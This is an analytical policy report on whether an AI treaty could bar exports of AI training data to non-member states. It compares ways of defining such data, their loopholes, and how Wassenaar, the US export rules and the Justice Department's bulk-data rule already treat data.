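# Restricting AI-related data to countries outside a treaty: definitions, trade law, sovereignty and costs

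## How data, AI training and export controls fit together

A treaty on artificial intelligence could forbid its members to send data useful for building AI to countries outside the treaty. The idea borrows from export control, the laws governments use to keep certain buyers from getting weapons, or goods with both civilian and military uses. AI export controls have so far concentrated on computer chips. Data is harder for customs officers to control because it has no physical form, it costs almost nothing to copy, and much of it is already on the open internet.

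"AI-related data" here means data whose transfer the treaty would restrict because it helps to build or improve AI systems. People disagree about how broad this category should be, partly because developers use data for quite different purposes at different stages of building a model.

### What data does in training

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to improve the model's outputs. Developers train a model in stages, using different data at each.

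In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers collect text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and junk, and run what remains through the model for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next word from the words so far. GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, is small by present standards, and its filtered dataset would fit on a pocket-sized hard drive. According to *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and used them to set around 175 billion weights.

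Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, but the model is not very useful until *post-training*. In one method, experts write example answers or record themselves doing a task, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. In another, *reinforcement learning*, the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from people who compare two answers or from a program that checks whether mathematics or code is correct. Post-training can use far less data than pretraining. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. This is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. A treaty that set its threshold in gigabytes would therefore miss some of the most valuable data.

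Over the past few years, developers have moved from collecting answers to building *practice environments* for models, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a software project with a bug in it. Barber and Denain describe how these work in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment-building startups. The environment determines which actions the model can take and what happens when it takes them. A task adds an instruction, such as building a table of revenue by region from raw figures, and a grader that checks the result. The model tries the task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that worked. Practice environments matter most for *agents*, AI systems that carry out work over many steps instead of answering a single question.

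The industry treats environments as data, although they are mostly software and one could fairly question whether they count. The companies that used to sell human-labelled examples now sell environments too, and Scale AI, one of those vendors, says nearly half of its new training-data projects involve them. Environments and expert demonstrations together make up what one can call *made-to-order training data*, which vendors build to an AI developer's specification.

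The last use of data is testing. Developers keep some questions and tasks out of training and use them to measure what the model can do, because a model that has trained on the test questions will score too well. Barber and Denain found that labs use the same environments for both training and testing, though one startup employee said there were ten to twenty times as many requests for training as for testing. A treaty that exempted test data, say to let outside states check their models for safety, would have to account for buyers who train on it.

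Some systems also take in data after training, when they look up documents to answer a question. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, describe data's whole route as a supply chain. It starts with anyone who posts a video or publishes a paper, passes through the firms that scrape, clean and sell data, and ends with developers and the people who test their models. Their list of data producers includes individual users, journalists, academics and ordinary businesses, so a broad rule could turn many people and businesses into exporters.

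### Why AI controls began with chips

Data is one of three technical inputs to AI. The CSET primer summarises how they relate: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." *Computing power* comes from specialised chips, wired together by the thousands in data centres. *Algorithms* are the methods, written as code, that determine a model's structure and how training changes its weights. Combining the three requires skilled people, whom some accounts count as a fourth input.

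Of the three inputs, governments tried to control chips first. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation. Outsiders can often spot a large data centre because it uses a lot of land and electricity. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced ones in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A government that can influence two or three companies can therefore influence the world's supply. In the paper's ratings of the three inputs, data compares badly with chips.

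| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | High | Low | Low |
| Ease of excluding others | High | Medium | Low |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium |

These are judgements, and Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs a lot of computing power, inclines them to see chips as important. The market shares are also some years old. Still, the ranking is hard to dispute, and policy debate has followed it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observes that debates about export controls have focused heavily on semiconductors, while debates about training data have mostly concerned copyright.

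Three properties of data explain its poor ratings. First, data is *non-rival*, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Two labs on different continents can train on the same dataset on the same day, but they cannot run different jobs on the same chip at full speed. Second, copying data is nearly free, and copies are as good as the original. Third, *exclusion* becomes very hard once data is public, because taking down the original does not remove the copies. An owner can lock data away before publication, which is presumably why Sastry and colleagues rate it "medium" on this count and not "low". Hausenloy and colleagues add that transfers of data are hard to detect, because they need no more hardware than a hard drive and senders can encrypt the data.

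A leak does more damage to a control on data than to one on chips. If smugglers get 5% of a shipment of chips past the border, the buyers have only that 5%, but if one employee carries out a copy of a dataset, the buyers have all of it. The United States faced this problem as early as the 1970s, when, as Sastry and colleagues recount, it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

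That comparison is a little too pessimistic about data, though. Data is free to copy, but the first version may be very expensive to produce. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, separates the content of a dataset, which anyone can copy without loss, from the work of cleaning, documenting and maintaining it, which takes scarce labour. Made-to-order data is nearly all labour of this kind. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and two founders said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Labs pay that premium so that competitors will not get the same tasks, which suggests that data can be kept secret at least some of the time.

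Training tasks also become outdated. Barber and Denain report that once a model succeeds in around 70% of its attempts at a task, a developer might drop that task and move on to harder ones. Stolen training environments therefore become less useful over time. A control on data is most likely to work for material that is private, costly to build and in need of constant renewal, and least likely to work for web pages that anyone can download.

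### Export controls and the rules that resemble them

An *export control* is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or to certain recipients, without government permission, called a *licence*. The item can be a machine, software or technical information. For software and technical information, an email or a remote login may count as the export.

In a typical system, the exporter first checks the item against a government list of technical descriptions of sensitive goods. Anything that matches is a *listed item*. The exporter then considers the *destination*, the *end user* (who will have the item) and the *end use* (what they will do with it). Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the last two can trigger a control even when the item is on no list. These provisions, called catch-all controls, cover cases such as ordinary software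 on its way to a chemical weapons programme. The exporter then applies for a licence, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. One common condition concerns *re-export*, which means sending an item from the country that first received it to a third country. Information already in the public domain is generally exempt, largely because published data is so hard to control.

Export controls are easy to confuse with other government rules that can stop data at a border, because the result for the company may look the same. In a hypothetical case, a medical software firm in Country A has paid radiologists to annotate 40,000 chest scans and dictate their reasoning for each one. An AI developer in Country B offers to buy a copy of the data.

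Under an export control, the firm would check whether annotated medical images appear on A's list, whether B is a restricted destination, and who the developer is. Even if the dataset is unlisted, a catch-all rule might require a licence if the developer belongs to an arms manufacturer. Officials might grant the licence on condition that the scans are never passed on to Country C.

*Data localisation* rules require companies to store or process data inside the country. The firm could breach such a rule by renting server space abroad for its own backups, even if it had no buyer. Some localisation laws require only that one copy stay in the country, and these would not prevent the sale to B.

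A *privacy rule on transfers abroad* is meant to protect the patients. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows personal data to be sent to a country whose protections the EU has found adequate, or under contracts that supply similar safeguards. If the firm removed every trace of the patients' identities from the scans, the privacy rule would no longer apply, but an export control aimed at AI still would, because the scans would be about as useful for training as before.

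A government imposes a *sanction* on a person, company or state in response to its conduct or to put pressure on it, so whether a sale is allowed depends on who the buyer is. If A had put the developer on a sanctions list, the firm probably could not sell it the scans, or even unrelated goods such as office furniture. If the developer were not on the list and B were under no wider embargo, sanctions would not affect the sale.

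All four rules can apply to one sale at once, and satisfying one does not satisfy the others. The treaty clause would be an export control by destination. Unless the drafters wrote in exceptions for particular users or uses, it would treat a children's hospital in an outside state the same as that state's army.

### Signing a treaty and being bound by it

People often call the countries such a clause would target "non-signatories". The word is imprecise and could cause serious problems in a treaty text. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, defines a *party* as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. It calls any other state a "third State", or more plainly, an *outside state*.

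A signature alone usually does not make a state a party to a treaty. Bradley (2011) notes in *Treaty Signature* that it can if the treaty provides for it, but in modern practice states often sign first and bind themselves later through *ratification*, a separate act that commonly follows a vote at home. The usual rule is that a state that has signed subject to ratification must, in the meantime, refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (IAEA, *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*). A signatory that sold its best datasets to outside states in the months before ratifying would at least risk being accused of breaching this duty.

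The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights has no provision on withholding data from outsiders, but it shows how wide the gap between signatories and parties can be. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the number of signatories at 21, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The Dutch government's treaty database records one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five to enter into force, and the Council of Europe specifies that at least three must come from its own member states, which do not include the EU. On those figures, the treaty had 21 signatories and no parties. If it had banned data transfers to "non-signatories", transfers to the United States would still have been allowed. A ban on transfers to "non-parties" would have covered every country, but no country would have been obliged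 to follow it because the treaty was not yet in force.

No treaty in force forbids its parties from sending AI-related data to countries outside the treaty. Some national export controls already cover certain data, and published drafts of AI treaties would keep chips from countries that don't join. Negotiators could also add a ban on sending those countries data.

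## What could count as AI-related data

A ban on sending AI-related data to countries outside a treaty would need to specify which data it covers. Read literally, the phrase covers almost all data, because developers can train some kind of model on almost anything, including novels, birdsong, chess games and shopping receipts. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) defines data as any information that a model is exposed to, in training or in use. That breadth suits the paper's argument that policymakers neglect data, but an export ban with the same scope would cover hotel bookings, invoices and holiday photographs, making the treaty an embargo on digital trade. Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, warns that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely usable training data without seriously disrupting AI development and commerce.

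At the other extreme, a definition so narrow that the ban covered only blueprints for nuclear weapons would change nothing, since governments already keep those secret. Where the line falls between these extremes determines how much trade the treaty would stop, who would need a licence, and whether an AI lab in an outside state would notice any effect.

What should count as AI-related data depends on what the treaty is for. Some drafters might want to keep particular dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus, from spreading. Others might want to slow all AI development outside the treaty, or to give outside states a reason to join. Laboratory data on viruses matters a great deal for the first aim and hardly at all for the others, while the reverse is true of a simulated office for training AI agents.

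A treaty could define AI-related data by its subject, its quantity, how it was prepared, the recipient's intended use, the buyer, or whether another AI model generated it. A good definition would cover the data that matters for the treaty's aim without restricting ordinary trade. It would let exporters tell in advance whether their data was covered, and it would still work after training methods changed.

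### Subject

A treaty could define the restricted data by subject, with a rule such as *no party shall permit the transfer to an outside state of data described in Annex A.* The annex would list the subjects, which might include weapons designs, or the genetic sequences of certain pathogens together with measurements of how well each variant infects human cells.

Gupta and colleagues argue for looking at content, although they write about regulating AI in general and do not propose an export ban. Laws and policy papers have mostly identified risky models by their size or by the computing power used to train them. Gupta and colleagues object that a small model with the right data can do as well as a large one. One of their comparisons concerns image segmentation, or marking which parts of a picture belong to which object, which is useful for assessing damaged buildings and also for picking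 targets. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, a general-purpose Google model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4.

The two models in that comparison differ in design and purpose as well as in data, so the scores show only that size does not settle what a model can do. A thought experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. A model with trillions of parameters, trained only on Shakespeare, might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. It is hard for a model to learn something that is missing from all the data its developer can get. Gupta and colleagues would therefore extend existing laws on classified material, personal identifiers and child abuse images to cover AI training, instead of writing new laws based on model size.

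A list of subjects does well on three of the four tests. Exporters can look it up, it touches little ordinary trade, and it would age slowly, because the danger of a pathogen does not depend on how developers train models. It does worse on the fourth test, catching the data that matters. Gupta and colleagues describe a process they call *derivation*, in which a model combines harmless pieces of information into something more sensitive. In their example, a model works out how to build a toy rocket from a beginner's physics textbook and a beginner's chemistry textbook, neither of which an annex would list. Large datasets are also a problem, because models are more likely to memorise unusual items than average ones. A few listed documents in a huge harmless collection could still matter, and the exporter would have to search the whole collection for them. The list is also almost useless to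 drafters who want to slow AI development generally, because the data that makes a model better at programming or bookkeeping isn't about a dangerous subject.

### Quantity

Regulators already use numerical thresholds for computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which set one at 10^26. A data threshold could look similar on paper, as in this clause with illustrative numbers: *no party shall permit the transfer to any one recipient in an outside state, within twelve months, of more than one trillion tokens of text, 100 million other records, or the personal records of 10,000 people.* Tokens are the word fragments that a program cuts text into before training.

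Data has no unit as uniform as the floating-point operation. Gupta and colleagues admit that it is unclear what counts as a "data point", and that token counts vary with the program that splits the text into tokens. One program might count "unbelievable" as one token and another as three, so the same file could be under or over the limit depending on the program used. Practice environments are even harder to measure, since there is hardly anything to count at the time of export. The software might fit on a memory stick, but a model that attempts the software's tasks a million times will produce a million new training examples after the export.

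Quantity is also a poor guide to usefulness, since the 1,000 or so examples that can be enough for fine-tuning fall far below any limit that would leave room for normal business. Even in pretraining, where volume matters most, data is a blunter gauge than computing power. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations in a training run, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that the best values of N and D grow in equal proportion as C increases. On that rule C grows with the square of D, so a developer with ten times as much computing power needs only about 3.2 times as much data (the square root of ten). Two training runs that a compute threshold separates easily may look quite similar when officials count tokens. Hausenloy and colleagues describe data needs as growing roughly in line with computing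 power, which does not fit this result and makes a data threshold look sharper than it would be.

Sellers could also get around a size limit by splitting a dataset. Ten vendors could each sell a tenth of it, and the buyer could join the pieces. Chip buyers split their orders too, but the data centre where the chips end up is hard to hide. Even when the data centre is found, *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, computing power can reveal that training took place but not what data the developer used.

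Compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Gupta and colleagues found that in less than a year, researchers raised the best accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 81.8% to 84.4% with models that needed 42% fewer operations. Regulators can respond by lowering the compute threshold from time to time. Lowering a data-size limit wouldn't work, because a limit low enough to catch 1,000 expert answers would catch almost every file a business sends.

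荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that China's draft export rules of October 2026 give numbers for a large model's training computation (10^26 operations) and size (2 trillion parameters), but describe the data behind it by official category, as "core" or "important" to the country.

The best quantity rule counts the people in the data. The unit is clear, and the harm from leaked medical or location records tends to grow with the number of people in them. But that harm is mostly surveillance or blackmail, and has little to do with how good the recipient's AI becomes.

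### Preparation

A third kind of rule would read, *If someone has labelled, selected or produced data to train or test an AI model, no party shall permit the transfer of that data to a state outside the treaty.* A narrower version would cover only training data made to order.

The reasoning is that the way data has been prepared is evidence of what it is for. Raw data usually needs structuring, labelling and trimming before a model learns well from it, and Brockmann notes that these steps build the goals of the future model into the dataset. A folder of street photographs could have many uses, but there is much less doubt about its purpose if someone has drawn a box around every armoured vehicle. Brockmann adds that many arms producers label their own data or commission a dataset privately, which makes it easier for officials to work out what the data is for.

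Made-to-order data is the clearest case of AI-related data, because a customer has described what it wants. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, points out that vendors must build every part of a training environment, including the graders, which he calls *verifiers*, and need specialists to do it. For one recent set of tests, the data vendor Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, including former management consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. They spent five to ten days building imaginary firms with internal files and working software. After delivery, the lab runs experiments, finds out what its model still cannot do, and returns to the vendor for more tasks, better verifiers or different experts.

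A drafter would have to decide how much of this package the rule covers. A vendor could sell the software as an ordinary office program and the imaginary firm's spreadsheets as sample files, and leave the outside lab to write the verifiers. A lawyer in a treaty country could also sign up directly on an outside lab's website and send in her corrections one at a time. Dagher would address some of these workarounds by restricting AI development services as well as datasets, using a list of categories that officials keep up to date.

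The preparation rule would need frequent updates. A rule written a few years ago about labelled examples could easily have missed training environments, which are mostly software. Otherwise the rule works well. It covers what labs pay for but not ordinary business records such as invoices, and a vendor who has the customer's specification would almost certainly know whether the rule applies. The main gap is data that is excellent for training even though nobody prepared it for that purpose.

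### Intended use and buyer

A rule could also depend on what the exporter knows about the customer's intended use. It could read: *no party shall permit a transfer when the exporter knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the recipient will use the data to train or test an AI model.* This rule would still apply after almost any change in AI techniques, because it does not mention specific ones. However, it is hard to apply in advance, because buyers can lie or change their minds. A company could buy a publisher's archive in 2027 for its staff to read, then train a model on it in 2029.

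The rule would also cover ordinary businesses, because AI is so common. A bank that trains a fraud filter and a farm-equipment maker that trains a sprayer to recognise weeds are both training AI models. Drafters could limit the rule to general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Such a threshold works best when applied to the buyer's chips, but a data vendor would then have to know something about its customer's data centre to tell whether the rule applied.

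A rule based on the buyer is easier to follow, because the exporter checks a name. It could read: *no party shall permit the transfer of data to an AI developer named in Annex B, or to any company that it owns or controls.* Dagher argues that this is realistic for data vendors because they serve only a handful of well-known customers, whereas a chatbot company has millions. New training methods would not make the rule outdated, but new companies would, and buyers could use resellers and shell companies to evade it. The rule would also cover data unrelated to AI, so a listed developer's branch office in a party to the treaty could not send payroll records to headquarters.

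Dagher considers only China, whose leading labs are few and well known. A treaty with a modest membership would need lists for well over a hundred outside states, and its members would have to agree on every name.

### Origin in another model

The last rule is aimed at distillation: *no party shall permit the transfer to an outside state of outputs from an AI model named in Annex C.* Read literally, the rule would cut outside states off from the leading chatbots, because even a translated email or a recipe is an output. Drafters would have to add a condition about use or volume, which would bring back the difficulties of those two rules. The company running the chatbot can see that one account has sent 500,000 systematic questions, but not what the customer does with the answers.

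Everyone else would struggle to know whether the rule applied to them, because people can't reliably tell from a paragraph of text whether a model wrote it. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss *watermarking*, where developers hide a statistical pattern in a model's outputs so that others can trace them to their source. How much this would help depends on how well the pattern survives editing and how many developers agree to use it.

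### Seven datasets under the six rules

The rules are easier to compare using particular cases. In each invented case below, the sender is in a state that is party to the treaty and the recipient is in a state outside it.

- **Encyclopedia dump:** a network of schools downloads the full text of a free online encyclopedia, a few billion words, for pupils to read offline.
- **Web crawl:** an AI developer named in Annex B obtains an unfiltered copy of web pages containing several trillion words.
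- **Coding solutions:** the same developer buys 2,000 programming problems with solutions that experts wrote for it.
- **Simulated office:** the same developer orders an imaginary company in which its agents can practise.
- **Hospital scans:** a university hospital receives 40,000 patients' chest scans with their doctors' original reports, and will train a model to spot tumours.
- **Weather records:** a national weather service receives forty years of hourly readings from 10,000 stations, and will train a forecasting model.
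- **Chatbot answers:** a small software firm, on no list, collects 500,000 answers to programming questions through an ordinary paid account and does not say why.

| Does the rule cover it? | Subject | Quantity | Preparation | Intended use | Buyer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia dump | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Web crawl | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Coding solutions | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
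| Simulated office | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Hospital scans | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Weather records | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot answers | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |

The quantity rule does nearly the opposite of what a treaty meant to slow AI development in general would need. It blocks the scans and weather records but allows the coding solutions, the simulated office and the chatbot answers. Lower limits would not fix this, because the scans and weather records will always be larger.

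The encyclopedia passes every test only because the recipient is a school network. If a listed developer downloaded the same file, the use and buyer rules would forbid it. That ban would achieve nothing, because the developer could get another copy anywhere. The usual exclusion for public information would fix this, but it would also exempt any web crawl that someone had already published, and therefore much of the raw material of pretraining. The drafters probably have to accept that loss. The preparation rule would still cover a private crawl that a lab had cleaned and filtered for its own training.

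The hospital scans are the most awkward case. A scan paired with a doctor's report is what a developer of medical AI would pay radiologists to produce, but these doctors were writing for their patients. The preparation rule therefore doesn't cover the file, although it would cover a practically identical one that someone had annotated for training. Drafters could replace "in order to train" with "suitable for training", but the rule would then cover nearly every well-kept archive. The use rule is too broad, because it would block data for tumour detection and storm warnings, which few people would want a treaty on advanced AI to prevent. Drafters could allow both uses by limiting the rule to general-purpose models.

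The preparation, use and buyer rules all give the same result for the coding solutions and the simulated office. This suggests combining the rules, which is roughly what Dagher proposes. His rule would list categories of data, such as training environments and experts' written-out reasoning, that vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers. Before selling such data to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who really owns the customer and what it will train, and would be liable for ignoring obvious warning signs. Publicly available datasets would be exempt. Of the seven cases, such a rule would block the coding solutions and the simulated office and allow the other five.

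Dagher advocates cutting Chinese labs off, and he says more about the rule's strengths than about ways around it. Every condition that exempts ordinary trade is also a possible loophole. Since the rule targets data built to a customer's specification, a vendor could build the simulated office first and then offer it to any buyer as a standard product. An outside government could also pay a vendor to build an environment and publish it, and the exemption for public data would then apply. The combined rule does not cover the chatbot answers, so a treaty meant to prevent distillation would need a separate clause.

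### Controls along the supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues instead propose regulating the people who handle data. Dangerous documents would contain *canary tokens*, unique strings of characters that the documents' producers register with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell AI developers which strings to look for, and developers would have to exclude any document containing one from their training data. They would also have to filter out harmful material according to official criteria. Above a certain threshold, developers and data vendors would disclose their datasets to an auditor. They would have to guard those datasets as carefully as model weights, because someone who stole the pretraining data might be able to rebuild a similar model. Vendors would also verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Governments would introduce canary tokens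 first, then reporting and customer checks, and add filtering and security rules only if necessary.

Hausenloy and colleagues have in mind developers that a regulator can give orders to, but a developer in a state outside the treaty doesn't have to scan, filter or report data. If that developer obtained the list of canary tokens, it could use them to find the dangerous documents. The security rules and customer checks are more useful for a treaty because they bind labs and vendors in its member states.

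The customer checks would still need a definition. Hausenloy and colleagues would apply them to large quantities or certain types of data, with thresholds that regulators set later. They also decline to define harmful content, sensibly, because people disagree about it. For instance, a developer may want to remove racist text, but a model may need to be trained on some to recognise and counter racism. They would instead make developers' choices visible through reporting. That may be enough within one country, but under a treaty vendors would tend to sell from whichever member country interpreted the rule most loosely.

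Still, the treaty's parties could introduce the customer checks before settling the definition. If vendors in treaty countries reported their sales for a year or two, officials would learn what labs outside the treaty buy, and could notice when a large order had been split into small ones. They could then base the definition's categories on that evidence. The reports would cover only the first sale, because buyers can pass on copies without the vendor's knowledge.

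### Synthetic data

*Synthetic data* is data that a model generates. Hausenloy and colleagues count it among the threats to their scheme, which depends on data passing from producers to developers. A lab that generates its training data in private has no supplier for anyone to check. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they still did not think synthetic data was a workable replacement for human data. Vendors now rely on it heavily. According to Dagher, they use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts at tasks, and Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on using AI models than on its own employees.

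This is why the table lists the origin of the coding solutions and the simulated office as "unclear". If an expert sketches a solution, a model writes it out and a second model checks it, drafters would have to specify how much of the result must come from a machine before it counts as an output. The preparation rule is easier to apply here, because the data is made to order whether people or models did the work.

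Synthetic data weakens the quantity rule further, because a model can turn 1,000 examples into a million paraphrases in an afternoon. Researchers are also working on *dataset distillation*, which shrinks a large dataset to a few examples that teach a model nearly as much. Gupta and colleagues assume that usable methods are still some way off, and say they would need to revisit their analysis if that changed.

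A subject list also becomes easier to get around. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that if regulation keeps a model from acquiring a dangerous skill, the model should not be able to generate data that teaches that skill. But this applies only to regulated models. A model in a state outside the treaty could generate such data, and developers there could train other models on it without anything crossing the treaty's border.

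Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, suggest that synthetic data may undermine controls on computing power as well as controls on data. This could happen through distillation, for example, because a lab that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from computing power that someone else paid for. Generating good data still takes a capable model and a lot of chips, so an outside state that lacked both could not easily replace the data the treaty withheld unless it could use the parties' models. If the treaty barred a vendor from selling an outside lab 2,000 coding solutions but let the lab ask a leading chatbot for 200,000, the ban might have little effect on the lab.

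## How existing export controls already treat data

Several governments already restrict exports of data, so a treaty's drafters would have rules to copy. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the American regulations that apply it treat some data as know-how for making sensitive goods. A newer American programme restricts transfers of Americans' personal data to six countries. China grades data by its importance to the state, and its ministries now propose to control AI models according to the data used to build them.

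To compare these systems, suppose an American company wants to sell two datasets to an AI developer in Shanghai. One holds the genomes of 5,000 people, with their names removed. The other is a practice environment where software agents learn to fix faulty code, and it contains no personal data. The environment would probably do more to improve the buyer's AI agents, but American law blocks the sale of the genomes and leaves the environment mostly unrestricted.

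### Data as technology

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that agree on common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses (dual-use goods). It is not a treaty. Each member copies the lists into its own law and decides for itself which licences to grant. The United States does this for civilian and dual-use goods through the Commerce Department's *Export Administration Regulations* (EAR). China is not a member.

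The lists have no general entry for training data, but data can still be controlled as *technology*. The Wassenaar states define technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product" (quoted by SIPRI). This information can take the form of blueprints, formulae, tables, manuals or expert help. Brockmann thinks the definition could conceivably cover training data, and even a finished model.

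A control on technology always depends on a listed product. The exporter first looks for a listed product that the information helps someone make or use. The information must then be *required* for that product, meaning that the information is what enables the product to reach or exceed the listed performance. Suppose a list covers sonar above a certain performance level, and a vendor has labelled thousands of underwater recordings so that one such sonar can tell submarines from whales. If the sonar could not reach the listed performance without the recordings, they might count as required. A marine biologist's collection of whale song would not count, even if a navy found it useful. Brockmann similarly reasons that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the test, even if the finished model were controlled, because they have so many uses.

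Software, which includes most of a practice environment, is controlled only if a list entry describes it or someone has *specially designed or modified* it for a listed product. Under the American version of the "specially designed" test, an exporter can often avoid control by showing that the developer always meant the software for both listed and unlisted products. Brockmann notes that governments differ in how strictly they read the phrase, so the same program may need a licence in one Wassenaar state but not in another.

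Training data fits these tests badly. The most basic problem is that no Wassenaar entry covers general-purpose AI models, the product their training data would be required for. The United States nearly filled that gap in January 2025, when the Commerce Department created an entry for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

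Even if models were on the list, the word "required" only works if someone can trace performance to a cause. Engineers can show that a missile needs a particular guidance table, but a model learns from millions of documents, and its developer may not know which of them gave it a skill. Brockmann raises a further difficulty with datasets that vendors build for many purposes and sell off the shelf. An army may find one useful even though nobody designed it specially for an army.

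Governments also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Officials can use the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to decide when to refuse a licence, and the controls already cover training data intended for such weapons. For AI in conventional weapons and policing, Brockmann finds no agreed list of uses that are too dangerous to supply. He suggests that states specify which uses should trigger a control, such as fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on when data counts as "required". They could also add entries for sensitive products such as facial recognition systems, with technical parameters that make the underlying data easier to classify. These changes would help with targeting and surveillance but do little about a simulated office, because its value to an AI lab has nothing to do with weapons.

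The public-domain exclusion in these rules would matter a great deal if a treaty copied it. Under Wassenaar, information is in the public domain once it is available without restrictions on passing it on, even if it is copyrighted. The EAR similarly exclude most published information, such as material posted on an open website, and much university research that its authors intend to publish. A company can therefore usually take its own unclassified data out of the controls by putting it online for everyone, including the buyers that the controls were meant to stop.

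The other feature is the *deemed export* rule. Under the EAR, an American company exports technology when it releases it to a foreign citizen inside the United States, unless that person is a permanent resident or has a similar protected status. Letting a foreign engineer in California read a controlled file on a screen can count as an export, and the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the file to her country. If a treaty on AI-related data included this rule and India stayed outside the treaty, a lab in a member state might need a licence before an Indian researcher on its staff could open its training data.

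The Wassenaar lists and the EAR pose almost no obstacle to exporting the genomes of the 5,000 people. The lists cover genetic material from certain dangerous pathogens, but a human genome is not information for making a listed product. The practice environment is also unlisted, since its purpose is to train an ordinary software agent. The company would still have to check for catch-all controls, which could apply if, for example, it knew that the buyer worked on chemical weapons.

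An American vendor would also have to check whether the buyer is on the Commerce Department's *Entity List* of foreign organisations. Exporters may need a licence to send listed organisations even ordinary American goods and software. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, so an American vendor would presumably need a licence to send it a practice environment. Dagher writes that "virtually no laws" govern American data vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies, which overstates the gap, at least for Zhipu. It is less clear whether the Entity List would stop an American lawyer from writing example answers for Zhipu, because the restriction would apply only if her answers counted as technology.

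### The Data Security Program

The United States has a second system that applies to data directly, whether or not the data relates to a listed product. In February 2024 President Biden issued an executive order declaring certain countries' access to Americans' personal data in bulk a threat to national security. The Justice Department (DOJ) then wrote a regulation titled *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, known as the Data Security Program. It took effect on 8 April 2025, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a University of Colorado guide for researchers, and was still in the federal code in July 2026.

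The guide lists six *countries of concern*: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also applies to *covered persons*, including people living mainly in those countries, companies based there, and foreign companies elsewhere that are at least half owned by such a country or by other covered persons. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the rule by buying through its subsidiary in Singapore.

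The programme covers six kinds of personal data, each above a threshold that the DOJ set based on the data's sensitivity. Transfers between the same two parties over twelve months count together toward the threshold.

| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as measurements of proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
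| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers linked to each other, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

These thresholds are low for a rule about "bulk" data. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025), a law blog's guide for companies, calls the definition somewhat contrary to the word's usual meaning. The rule has no threshold for *government-related data*, which includes location data for areas around certain official sites and data that a seller markets as being about government employees.

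The programme's rule applies to anonymised and encrypted data in the same way as to any other data, because a foreign government might re-identify people by combining datasets, or break the encryption later. A treaty on AI-related data would also need to cover anonymised data, but because removing names barely makes data less useful for training.

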